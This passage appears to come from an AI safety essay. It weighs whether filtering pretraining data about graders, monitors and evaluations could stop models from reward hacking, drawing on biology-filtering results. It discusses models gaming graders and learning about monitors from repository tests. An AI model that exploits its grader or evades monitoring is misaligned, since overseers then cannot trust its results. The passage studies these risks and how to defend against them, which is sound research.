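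Filtering out that association might stop narrow cheating from spreading into general bad behaviour. But it might also weaken the one-line remedy, which relies on the model understanding what hacking is and what it means for someone to permit it. The experiment didn't include a model without that background, so either effect could be larger.

### From biology to graders

O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering only on biology, so we can only infer how far their results apply to knowledge of training. They noticed that filtering suppressed scientific knowledge, while other researchers who filtered toxic text sometimes ended up with less robust models. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, and fails for general tendencies that a model can show without knowing anything precise.

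Knowledge of training includes both specific facts and general ideas. The design of a particular monitor or the wording of a particular evaluation is about as specific as a fact of virology, and a model could plausibly remain ignorant of it. But the idea that somebody checks one's work and rewards what looks right also comes up in writing about school exams, sports, job interviews and dog training, so a model could learn it even if every paper on reinforcement learning were removed from its training data. This general knowledge is also harder to filter by vocabulary. A blocklist can catch virology by the names of pathogens, but people write about graders with common words like "test", "score" and "check", and a filter that dropped every document with two of those words would remove much of the internet.

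Filtering out knowledge of graders is in one respect easier than filtering out biology. The biology filter had to withstand an attacker who could fine-tune the model on 300 million tokens of the missing text, whereas no developer would deliberately fine-tune a coding model on essays about its own grader. But a coding model can get similar information from the tests in a repository it works on, much as the filtered models used the abstract in their prompt without difficulty. Reinforcement learning also rewards whatever the grader scores highly, whether or not the model has ever read about graders.

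The most promising targets for a filter are therefore probably detailed accounts of particular monitors and evaluation protocols. Developers can also keep these accounts unpublished, but then outside researchers cannot check whether the monitors and protocols work.
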